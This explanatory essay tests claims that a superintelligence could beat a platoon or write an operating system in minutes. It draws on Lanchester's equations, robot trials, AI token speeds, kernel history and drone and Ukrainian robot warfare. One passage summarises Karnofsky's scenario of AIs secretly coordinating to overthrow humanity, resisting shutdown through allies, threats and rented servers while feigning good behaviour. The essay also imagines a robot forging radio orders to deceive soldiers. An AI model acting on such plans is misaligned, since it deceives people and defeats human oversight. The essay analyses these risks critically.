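These equations imply that *aR*² − *bN*² stays constant throughout the fight, which is Lanchester's square law. The robots win if this quantity is positive at the start. To beat 30 soldiers, one robot must therefore be more than 900 times as effective as one soldier (*a* > 900*b*). The threshold is so high because 30 soldiers do 30 times as much damage per second as one, and the robot needs 30 times as long to disable them all.

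If the soldiers can only fight one at a time, as in a narrow corridor, or if both sides fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. Then the robot only needs to be 30 times as effective as a soldier.

The square law also gives a duration. With one robot, the time until the last soldier is out of action is

*t* = artanh(*N*√(*b*/*a*)) / √(*ab*)

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Suppose the robot is 3,600 times as effective as a soldier. Then √(*b*/*a*) is 1/60, the bracket is 0.5, its artanh is 0.55, and the fight lasts about 33/*a*. If the robot disables one soldier a second, that is 33 seconds. At one every ten seconds it is 5.5 minutes. Either result would make the claim about minutes true.

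So the claim depends on whether a robot could be 3,600 times as effective as a soldier. Tactical skill alone seems unlikely to provide that. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz concluded from the battles of his time that even the most talented general would find it very hard to beat an army twice as large as his own. A superintelligence might be far better than the human generals he was comparing, but it would have to beat a force thirty times as large as its own. Armour would help more. If rifles can't damage the robot, *b* is zero and the fight lasts 30/*a*, however many soldiers are shooting. The robot then wins for the same reason that a tank would, and its intelligence contributes little. The soldiers could respond with a weapon that penetrates the armour.

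The model's worst fault here is treating a robot as something that can be partly lost. At a ratio of 3,600, the equations end with no soldiers and 0.87 of a robot. A fraction like that makes sense for an army that has lost 13% of its strength, but a single robot is either working or not.

We can correct this by treating each loss as random. When *n* soldiers are left, the probability that the robot disables one of them before any of them disables it is *a*/(*a* + *nb*). Multiplying these probabilities for *n* from 1 to 30 gives the robot's chance of winning.

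| Robot's effectiveness compared with one soldier | Result under the square law | Robot's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | Soldiers win | About 1 in 150,000 |
| 900 times | Draw | 60% |
| 3,600 times | Robot wins | 88% |
| 46,000 times | Robot wins | 99% |

In this version, the robot has a better than even chance of winning at 900, where the equations give a draw. But someone who says a robot "could defeat a platoon" probably means it would win reliably, which requires a far greater advantage than the square law implies.

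Lanchester's equations also assume that everyone can see and shoot at everyone else from the first moment, at a constant rate, and that nobody hides, runs out of ammunition or calls for help. They assume that both sides fight to the end, which soldiers seldom do. If the platoon gave up after losing nine of its thirty members, the square law would require a ratio of only 459. For a battalion of 500 that fought to the end, it would require 250,000, and the fight would last more than eight minutes at one soldier a second.

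Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a superintelligent robot, so the equations can show only how large an advantage it would need.

### Reliability and dexterity

A robot fighting alone also has to keep working. In the 1,500 metres at the Beijing games, Inami and colleagues' G1 came seventh of 35 robots, only seven of which finished. In the 400 metres semifinal, it ran diagonally across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. The team could not establish why because the robot had recorded no log, but its lane detection had looked abnormal beforehand. Tiangong Ultra, one of the fastest robots, hit a padded barrier at the end of an 8.86-second run and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, told the Associated Press that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

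Robots have more trouble recovering from a push at high speed. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a robot recovered from every shove at 5.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s it recovered from 72% of sideways shoves and 56% of backward ones, because its joints had almost no torque left to correct its balance. The shoves changed its speed by 1 m/s, so a collision with a soldier might have a similar effect.

Robots have improved quickly at longer races but still fail often. Only six of the 21 robots in Beijing's 2025 half-marathon finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). In 2026, when about 40% of the robots ran without remote control, the Straits Times reported that some tripped over kerbs, gave off smoke or veered off course after a passing buggy. One crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people had to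 help it up.

Factory trials show how well robots handle objects, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In March 2026, a robot made by the Chinese company Xiaomi spent three hours fitting nuts to car parts. It fitted both sides correctly 90.2% of the time and took 76 seconds per operation, according to the Russian site Astera in *Робот Xiaomi отработал полную восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе*. At that success rate, a robot would complete thirty independent actions in a row without a mistake less than 5% of the time, compared with 97% of the time at a 99.9% success rate.

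Xiaomi later tested two humanoids for 8 hours 5 minutes on a simpler job, sorting flexible plastic panels. They recharged twice and dropped one panel, which another robot picked up. The Italian site Innovation Post pointed out in *Xiaomi ci riesce* that Xiaomi did not disclose how long the recharging took or whether people had to step in.

The American company Figure AI reported even longer trials. Its robots sorted 249,560 parcels in about 200 hours, working in shifts of three to four hours, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. In another test, a Figure robot powered through a cable walked 560 kilometres on a treadmill in nine days. These results suggest that the mechanical parts can last through a short fight, though walking on a treadmill doesn't test how they handle obstacles such as kerbs.

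The best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The article also describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But it adds that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that working outdoors is harder still. A robot fighting a military unit on a battlefield would have to work outdoors and succeed at the first attempt.

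A superintelligence could probably correct many of these failures, such as the misread lane and the badly judged stop. It might also design a far better body than any robot has today. But designing, building and testing that body would take time, and the robot would still face fast bullets and slippery mud.

### Avoiding a fair fight

A superintelligence would have no reason to accept the fight described so far. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that decisive results in war have usually involved an approach that caught the opponent unprepared. A machine that plans better than any general would surely look for such an approach.

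Under the square law, if the robot disabled ten soldiers before the others responded, the ratio it needed would fall from 900 to 400, because only twenty would remain. If it could fight all thirty in six separate groups of five, it would need a ratio of only 150, or 30 if it could fight them one at a time. But the robot needs time to learn where the soldiers are, wait until they separate and get close unnoticed, so although the fighting is shorter, the whole operation takes longer.

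Using more robots helps even more, because a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its number. Ten robots would each have to be only nine times as effective as a soldier. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, so ten would cost about 1.7 million yuan. A platoon could well lose to ten robots if they were good enough, but that would not show that one robot could defeat it.

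The robot might avoid a fight altogether by persuading the platoon to leave. It could read out a forged order to withdraw in half a minute, and if the soldiers obeyed, the robot would have won in the sense that they had given up their task. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a superintelligence to defeat a platoon within minutes. However, the soldiers would still listen at human speed, and the robot would first have to get onto their radio network and learn whose orders they obey.

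Holden Karnofsky makes the general case for avoiding a fair fight in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity together, and argues that they could succeed even if each were no cleverer than a person. Using estimates by researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

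Karnofsky argues that AIs could make it harder for people to switch off their computers by earning money, recruiting human allies through promises or threats, and having them rent property and servers in the allies' names. The AIs could then build robots and weapons, or take control of equipment that people already use. Meanwhile, most of them would behave well and wait for a good opportunity, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

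The argument depends on the AIs coordinating without anyone stopping them in time, and Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative. He expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions can happen despite them.

His scenario is a long campaign, in which the AIs need time to earn money, find allies and build factories. Better robots could shorten it. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble others like itself could exist in less than two years. The last battle might be over in minutes, but the platoon would face hundreds of machines that had been watching it for weeks, rather than one robot.

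## How much work an operating system takes

Writing an operating system doesn't require moving or fighting in the physical world, so it looks easier to do quickly than defeating a military unit. How long it takes depends on the system. Today's Linux kernel has more than 4,000 times as many lines as the first version, and people call both operating systems.

### Four systems and the work behind them

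Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Labs, wrote the first version of Unix, which later inspired Linux, in the summer of 1969, while his wife was in California for a month. He gave himself a week each for the operating system, the shell (which reads typed commands), the editor and the assembler (which turns a programmer's instructions into machine code). The work took "essentially one person for a month", he told the historian Michael Mahoney in *The Unix Oral History Project*. Until then, Thompson had been writing his programs on another computer and carrying them over on paper tape (Bell Labs, 2002).

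That month followed a lot of preparation. Dennis Ritchie (1984), who developed Unix with Thompson, recalled that Thompson had already written a detailed simulation of the file system he had in mind. Thompson had also started an operating system for a larger computer, the GE-645. Its kernel got as far as typing a greeting, and Ritchie considered even this a notable accomplishment because the machine was so complicated. Unix's design also owed a lot to two earlier systems, Multics and the Berkeley Timesharing System, according to *PDP-7 UNIX*.

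Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, finished version 0.01 of Linux in September 1991. *1.0.9 kernel release history* (Riley) puts it at 10,239 lines. According to the release notes, quoted by Linux Today, it could use a hard disk, a screen, a keyboard and serial lines, but some of the requests that programs make to a kernel did not work yet. Users also needed Minix, another small operating system, to start it (Torvalds, 1991).

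The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in January 2025, having doubled in under ten years, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. More than half of it is drivers, the programs that operate particular devices. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the Linux blogger sk counted the lines in a June 2026 version with four tools. Two gave 42.6 million, of which about 32.4 million were code and the rest comments and blanks. The drivers for AMD's graphics chips alone take up 6.35 million lines, about 600 times the length of Linux 0.01.

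Nobody has recorded how much work went into all this. One of sk's tools estimates that rebuilding the kernel would take 595 people more than 18 years and cost $1.47 billion. The estimate comes from COCOMO, an old formula that raises the number of lines of code, in thousands, to the power 1.05, then multiplies by 2.4 to get the effort in person-months. The formula doesn't account for how hard the code is to write or how well it has to work.

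That omission matters for seL4, a very small kernel whose developers proved mathematically that it works as intended. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. COCOMO's estimate for that much code is about two person-years, but the developers, a research group called Trustworthy Systems, put the real total at about 25. Most of the difference presumably comes from the proof, which is 200,000 lines long. The 25 person-years also include new research and tools, so a second kernel of this kind should take less.

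### How long the typing takes

Linux source code averages about 37 bytes a line, or roughly 10 tokens, so a 10,000-line system is about 100,000 tokens and a 40-million-line system is about 400 million. At 100 tokens a second, a model that wrote every line correctly the first time and generated no reasoning tokens would finish the small system in about 17 minutes and the large one in about 46 days.

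The assumed speed of 100 tokens a second is higher than the strongest models reach in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, reports 62 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Special hardware is much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, on Cerebras chips. Cerebras chips also run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 981 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis verified that figure, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026).

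Weaker models reach the highest speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* lists 1,538 tokens a second for Celeris-1, which scores 6 on the firm's intelligence index, compared with 53 for Astra. The chip company Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that it builds into the silicon. Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model dates from July 2024 and that Taalas stores its parameters at low precision to make them fit.

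| Tokens a second | 10,000 lines | 40 million lines | 40 million lines in 1,000 parallel streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (GPT-6 Astra) | 31 min | 86 days | 2 h 3 min |
| 100 (assumed) | 17 min | 46 days | 67 min |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast) | 2 min 13 s | 6.2 days | 9 min |
| 981 (Kimi K2.6) | 1 min 42 s | 4.7 days | 7 min |
| 17,000 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6 s | 6.5 h | 24 s |

To write 10,000 lines in ten seconds, a model must output 10,000 tokens a second. Llama on the Taalas chip is fast enough, but it is very unlikely to write a working kernel. The strongest models would need about two minutes on the fastest hardware. Cerebras (2026) extrapolates from its own tests that its newest machine could run models of more than 10 trillion parameters at over 1,000 tokens a second, about a tenth of the required speed. A tenfold increase is plausible, so output speed alone gives little reason to doubt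 that a machine could one day write a small operating system in seconds.

Generating the code is also cheap. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the small system costs $4 and the large one $16,000. Anthropic also sells a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. The $16,000 covers only output tokens, so comparing it with COCOMO's $1.47 billion doesn't show that software has become 90,000 times cheaper.

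However, typing is only a small part of real coding work, as its price shows. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens, so typing out a small kernel of 100,000 tokens would cost $5. Running Astra on a set of coding tests costs an average of $7.09 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The tasks presumably cost more because the model also reads a lot of existing code, reasons about it and writes drafts that it throws away.

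Human developers also clearly spend most of their time on something other than typing. Each new version of Linux adds about 400,000 lines, and more than 2,000 developers contributed to version 7.1, so the kernel grows by roughly 200 lines per developer in about two months. This figure leaves out the lines that developers replace or delete. A quick typist could type 200 lines in half an hour.

### Dividing the work

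The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 copies of a model can write at once without needing to know what the others are writing. About 1,000 subagents reportedly worked on the eight-day prototype built with Claude Fable 5.2. In a real kernel, a disk driver has to request memory from the memory manager, so whoever writes the driver must know the request's name, what information to send and what comes back. Programmers call an agreement on these details an interface, and 1,000 writers form 499,500 pairs that might need one.

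The obvious solution is for one copy to write all the interfaces first. Suppose they make up 1% of a 40-million-line system. At 750 tokens a second, one copy takes 89 minutes to write them, and the other 1,000 then finish the rest in nine minutes. One percent may well be too low, because a quarter of the lines in Linux are in header files, which mainly describe the functions and data that one part of a program makes available to others. But many of those lines are automatically generated lists for graphics chips. A good designer would also divide the interfaces among several copies, after first settling how the largest parts fit together.

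With more copies, each has less to write but also less time to coordinate with the others. Typing the whole system in ten seconds at 750 tokens a second per copy would take about 53,000 copies, each writing 750 lines without seeing the others' work.

### Waiting for other machines

Even with a single copy, a whole task speeds up by less than the model does. OpenAI's fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol produces tokens up to 14 times as fast as the ordinary one, but Cerebras (2026) reports that it completed a sample of office and engineering tasks only 5.6 times as fast. On difficult exam questions, which involve less waiting, the gain was 6.9 times. These are the company's own figures. If tokens came 14 times as fast during the office and engineering tasks, external time (*E* in *T* = *W*/*s* + *E*) was about 12% of the original total, and an infinitely fast model would finish those tasks only about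 nine times as fast as the ordinary version.

Writing a kernel involves more waiting than an office task. One of sk's tools took 4 minutes 37 seconds to count the lines in Linux, although another took less than a minute. Compiling is much more work than counting. A server with a hundred or more processor cores can compile a common configuration of Linux in tens of seconds, and a version with nearly every driver in minutes. After a correction, the compiler only has to redo the affected files, but few people would expect a new kernel to work after one round of corrections.

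Once the operating system is written, somebody has to start it. An emulator, a program that imitates a computer, can start a small kernel in a second or two. A real computer first runs its own start-up checks, which can take several minutes on a large server.

Some facts about hardware also can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Torvalds's first release worked only with a Finnish keyboard, and he said he couldn't easily change this because he didn't have an American one. Writing a driver requires knowing which numbers to send to a device and what its replies mean. If the manufacturer hasn't published this, the programmer has to send commands and watch what happens. A superintelligence would probably need far fewer attempts, but it would still need the device. Writing an operating system in seconds would therefore be much easier if the system only had to run on an emulator or on one well-documented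 computer.

Some faults appear only after a computer has run for a long time. Windows 95 could freeze after 49.7 days because it counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 2³² of them. Linux had a similar counter, and its developers set it to start just below its maximum so that it returns to zero five minutes after the computer starts. This exposes the problem in minutes instead of weeks, but it works only for a fault that somebody has already thought of. A tester who doesn't know what to look for can run thousands of computers at once. That helps to find rare faults, but a fault that takes a month to develop on each computer will still take a month to appear.

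Security flaws can stay hidden even longer. Dirty COW, a flaw that let ordinary users take control of a Linux computer, was in the kernel for nine years before its discovery in 2016. A superintelligence could read all 40 million lines far faster than people can, so its review need not take nine years. But if success means that nobody can break into the system, testing it would still take time because outsiders would have to try to break in.

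### Brooks and the hard part of software

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* why better tools keep disappointing people. He distinguished software's accidental difficulties, which come from tools such as an awkward programming language or a slow compiler, from its essential difficulties, which come from the problem itself. The essential difficulties include deciding exactly what the program should do and how its parts should work together.

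Brooks argued that earlier inventions had already removed most of the accidental difficulty. By Amdahl's law, applied here to people, removing the rest would make programmers ten times as productive only if it made up more than nine tenths of their work. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

Typing is an accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense, so producing 750 tokens a second doesn't make software 750 times easier to produce. His argument is weaker against a superintelligence, because he was asking how much tools could help human designers. A superintelligence would also do the designing, and with a large enough *s* it could get through years of design work in a few seconds.

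Two parts of the essential difficulty would remain even then. Brooks pointed out that software has to conform to other people's arbitrary conventions, such as the layout of a disk or the commands of a printer, which a machine can look up but can't deduce. The machine also has to find out what its users want. The order "Write an operating system" leaves out which computer the system is for and which programs it must run, and a person will take several seconds to answer even one question about this. A machine can finish in seconds only if the order is complete or the customer accepts its guesses.

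### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof could remove much of the waiting, because it replaces tests with reasoning. The proof for the seL4 kernel shows that the code always does what a precise description of the kernel requires, a property Klein (2009) calls functional correctness. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

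Compilers provide good evidence that proof can save testing time. According to the seL4 project's website, researchers tested many compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs to find errors. CompCert, which has a proof of correctness, was the only compiler in which they found no wrongly translated code in six years of processor time. Spread over 1,000 processors, that search would still take more than two days.

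Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, can seem to rule out this shortcut. It concerns what programs do rather than their text. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

If a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the number 7, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. We could change a program *P* so that it prints nothing while it runs, then prints 7 at the end. The new program would print 7 exactly when *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether every program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

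The theorem applies to a superintelligence too, but it rules out only a method that works on every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct, as the seL4 proof shows, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every possible state, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states. A machine that writes its own operating system doesn't need a universal checker, since it can choose a design that it knows how to prove correct.

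At 10 tokens a line, though, the seL4 proof comes to 2 million tokens, more than 20 times as many as the code. GPT-5.6 Sol at its fastest would need about 44 minutes to output it, even with no time spent working out the steps. A superintelligence could conceivably prove a small kernel correct in seconds if it found a much shorter proof or thought in something faster than tokens.

A proof also covers only what its authors include. When Trustworthy Systems gave its figures, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and left out the assembly language and the code that starts the kernel. The seL4 project still tests the kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the code is correct. If the hardware doesn't behave as documented, even a perfect proof will not reveal the mismatch.

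### New code and remembered code

A fair test has to exclude copying, and copying from memory is hard to detect. Torvalds's licence for Linux 0.01 required anyone who redistributed it to make the full source available, and the code of Thompson's first Unix is also public. Both are very probably in the training text of many language models.

It would be unfair to require more originality from a machine than from Thompson, who borrowed ideas from Multics, or Torvalds, who wrote a kernel that resembled Minix but, he said, used none of its code. Comparing the machine's code with public code could show whether it had copied long passages, but not whether it had copied a design and changed the names.

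A better test would ask for something that doesn't exist yet. The examiners could invent a processor with its own set of instructions, write an emulator for it, and choose a few programs that the finished system has to run. They would give the machine the processor's manual when timing starts. The machine could still use everything it knew about operating systems, as Thompson did, but it couldn't recall a finished one. The emulator would avoid most of the delays of real hardware, so this would be a fairly generous test of whether a machine can write a small operating system in seconds.

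## Machines against people in simulations, exercises and war

Lanchester's equations give the advantage that one robot would need against a platoon, but nobody knows how large an advantage a superintelligent robot would have. The available evidence comes from weaker machines that have competed against people in simulators, on racetracks, in the air and in war. No single general-purpose robot defeated an alert unit in any of these cases, but they show what kinds of contest machines win, how long the machines take and how much help they get.

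### A simulated dogfight

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. Eight teams had trained agents to fly a simulated F-16. The best agent, Falco, came from a small company called Heron Systems. Its opponent, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours of flight time in the F-16.

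All five fights started from neutral positions, and Falco usually won as soon as the two aircraft met. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, and still lost. The whole contest took ten minutes, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. So an AI has beaten a highly trained fighter pilot within minutes, at least in a simulator.

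The simulator helped Falco a lot. It supplied the exact position and motion of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Each side damaged its opponent by keeping it inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, without having to fire a gun. The cone is about 16 metres across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. Falco was extremely good at holding its aim. Both aircraft also routinely broke the safety rules for training flights, which keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid shots from nearly head-on. Banger thought the habits he had formed under those rules put him at a disadvantage, though the rules would not apply in a real fight.

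Other conditions favoured Banger. He sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, so he didn't feel the accelerations of a real dogfight. He could also change his tactics from one fight to the next, while the organisers did not allow Falco to learn during the contest.

The ten minutes also leave out the preparation. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks on at least four billion examples. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, so if each example was one adjustment, it had practised for the equivalent of almost 13 years of flying. Only a simulator can provide that much practice in five weeks. Falco could only fly an F-16 against another F-16, so it seems fair to count those five weeks as work on this task.

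### Drone races

A racing drone has to cope with real air, cameras and collisions. Human pilots fly by first-person view (FPV), wearing a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. AI has raced champion pilots several times since 2022, with mixed results.

| Races | How the AI located its drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich time trials, June 2022 | External motion-capture system | AI faster than all three champions |
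| Swift, published in 2023 | Onboard camera and motion sensors | AI won 15 of 25 races |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | One onboard camera and motion sensors | AI won all three of its knockout heats |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Onboard cameras and sensors | Human won the final 5–4 |

In the Zurich time trials, the AI reacted faster than the pilots and had almost perfect measurements of the drone's position from a motion-capture system, according to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between the same three champions and Swift, an AI that flew without external measurements. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track. Swift won most of its races against each champion, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one.

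Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, while expert pilots took 220 on average. At 22 metres a second, about Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, but that would explain only about a quarter of its half-second lead. It gained the rest on the track, especially in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimised its path over a longer stretch than the pilots, who plan at most one gate ahead.

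The pilots had advantages too. Their cameras took 120 pictures a second, compared with 30 for Swift's. They could also keep racing after a full-speed crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent and four from collisions with a gate. Swift did not know where its opponent was, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

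Guido de Croon, a robotics researcher at Delft University of Technology, pointed out in a commentary that wind, changing light and other drones would be hard for such a system to handle, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. He was later on the team that won in Abu Dhabi in 2025, where the organisers allowed each AI drone only one camera and no external help. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. Its best official time for two laps was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds.

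The AI's victories were less one-sided than those times suggest. The official results list no finishing time for any of its three human opponents in their heats against it, so they presumably crashed or gave up. The AI has no finishing time in the final either.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the system and found that the faster ones were less reliable. Their most reliable version completed 88.4% of 43 flights, each of which lasted at least about 23 seconds. If it kept failing at that rate, it would complete a five-minute flight only about one time in five. Most of the failures came from hardware or development work, so a finished product might do much better. But the system had no way of detecting other drones, and it hit one in a separate race between four AI drones.

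The human victory came nine months later. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim often let the AI take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. They were tied at four wins each when the AI clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the AI's team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera and that disturbances from a nearby drone could make it lose control. Soldiers fighting a robot would try to cause similar problems.

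### AI in real fighter jets

After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA and the Air Force had AI agents fly a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. It first flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from simulation.

In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew practice dogfights for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

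Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the AI won. The tests show that AI can fly a jet safely in a dogfight, but not whether it fights better than a person. Progress is also much slower outside a simulator. In a simulator, Falco practised for the equivalent of years in five weeks, while the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

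The German defence company Helsing (2025) tested an AI agent called Centaur in combat at longer distances, where pilots fight with missiles and usually can't see each other. In May and June 2025, Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E against another Gripen with a human pilot. It manoeuvred the aircraft and told the safety pilot on board, who could take over at any time, when to fire. Helsing says that Centaur can acquire decades of simulated experience in 24 hours. The company didn't name a winner in its announcement.

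### An exercise in Estonia

Military exercises can test machines against whole units, though without live fire. In May 2025 Estonia hosted Hedgehog, an exercise with more than 16,000 troops from twelve NATO countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy had used drones to notionally destroy 17 armoured vehicles and make 30 other strikes in about half a day. An Estonian who helped run the drone side said the mock enemy force had eliminated two battalions in a day.

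Two mechanised battalions have far more than seventeen vehicles, so he presumably meant that the battalions could no longer fight. He also seems to have been describing what the whole opposing force did. People flew the drones, helped by software that combined reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. The troops they attacked had reportedly done little to hide their tents and vehicles.

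In an exercise, umpires decide which strikes count. Without knowing their rules, it is hard to tell how many of these attacks would have succeeded against jamming, nets and soldiers shooting back. Even if every strike would have worked, the exercise showed only that a few skilled people with many drones could cripple a large, poorly hidden force in hours, not that one robot could do it in minutes.

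### Robots at the front in Ukraine

On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry. It used dozens of robots and drones, including exploding FPV drones and ground vehicles with machine guns, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground FPV drones*. The spokesman said the attack had destroyed Russian positions but did not specify which ones or when, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024*.

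People remotely controlled the ground robots at Lyptsi, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

In summer 2025 another Ukrainian unit used machines to make soldiers surrender. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes a video of the attack. Several small robot vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a Russian position while an aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One vehicle drove in and exploded while the others waited. Somebody in the trench then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines.

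The Ukrainian commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that his unit had taken the position "without a single shot being fired", although the attack involved bombs. He also called it the first time in history that ground robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) consider this hard to corroborate in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the capture of a position by machines alone, apparently referring to the same operation. Officials did not say how long the operation took, according to Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine’s latest battlefield move*, so it isn't evidence that machines can or can't do this in minutes.

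Machines have already defeated soldiers, if "defeat" means making them give up their position. But only two soldiers surrendered, and they faced several machines controlled by a person miles away. They may also have surrendered because they expected the Ukrainian army to keep sending robots, a threat that a lone robot could not pose.

The closest example from Ukraine to one robot fighting a unit comes from the army corps that includes Zinkevych's brigade. The corps said that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a recharge every two days. The corps has an obvious interest in telling such stories, and we can't work out how effective the robot was without knowing how many soldiers attacked or how often. The robot was also defending a position, which is easier than crossing open ground to attack one.

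Few ground robots last that long. Most survive for about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. They are slower and easier to see than small aerial drones, though they can carry much heavier loads.

In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 ground robots armed with grenades and explosives towards Russian lines, without any soldiers. Axe (2026), in *28 Ukrainian Ground Robots Armed With Grenades And Explosives Rolled Out*, calls this a record for an uncrewed assault. There were almost as many robots as there are soldiers in a platoon, but Russian drones were already in position and defeated them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe argues that the defeat hardly matters, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack might succeed. That may be right about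 the war, but the argument depends on replacing lost robots, which someone with a single robot can't do.

Ukraine uses so many robots partly because it has too few soldiers (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*). Its ground robots carried out 2,900 missions in November 2025, more than 9,000 in March 2026, and more than 25,000 a month by August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Deccan Herald says the March missions were armed, but Dagens gives the same figure for all missions, most of which probably involved moving supplies or wounded soldiers. The August figure also includes supply and evacuation missions, so the totals show that robots have become useful at the front but don't measure how often they defeat anyone.

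### How much the machines decide for themselves

CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without a person, on the Ukrainian battlefield. Some of its figures date from 2024, so this may have changed. AI handles individual tasks, such as recognising targets and steering a drone over the last stretch of its flight.

According to the study, even this limited automation raises the share of FPV drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so an attacker needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. The module that guides the drone automatically costs $50 to $100. It helps mainly because the drone no longer needs a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot at the end of its flight. In 2024, however, Ukraine's armed forces bought only 10,000 drones with AI, while the country made about two million drones of all kinds.

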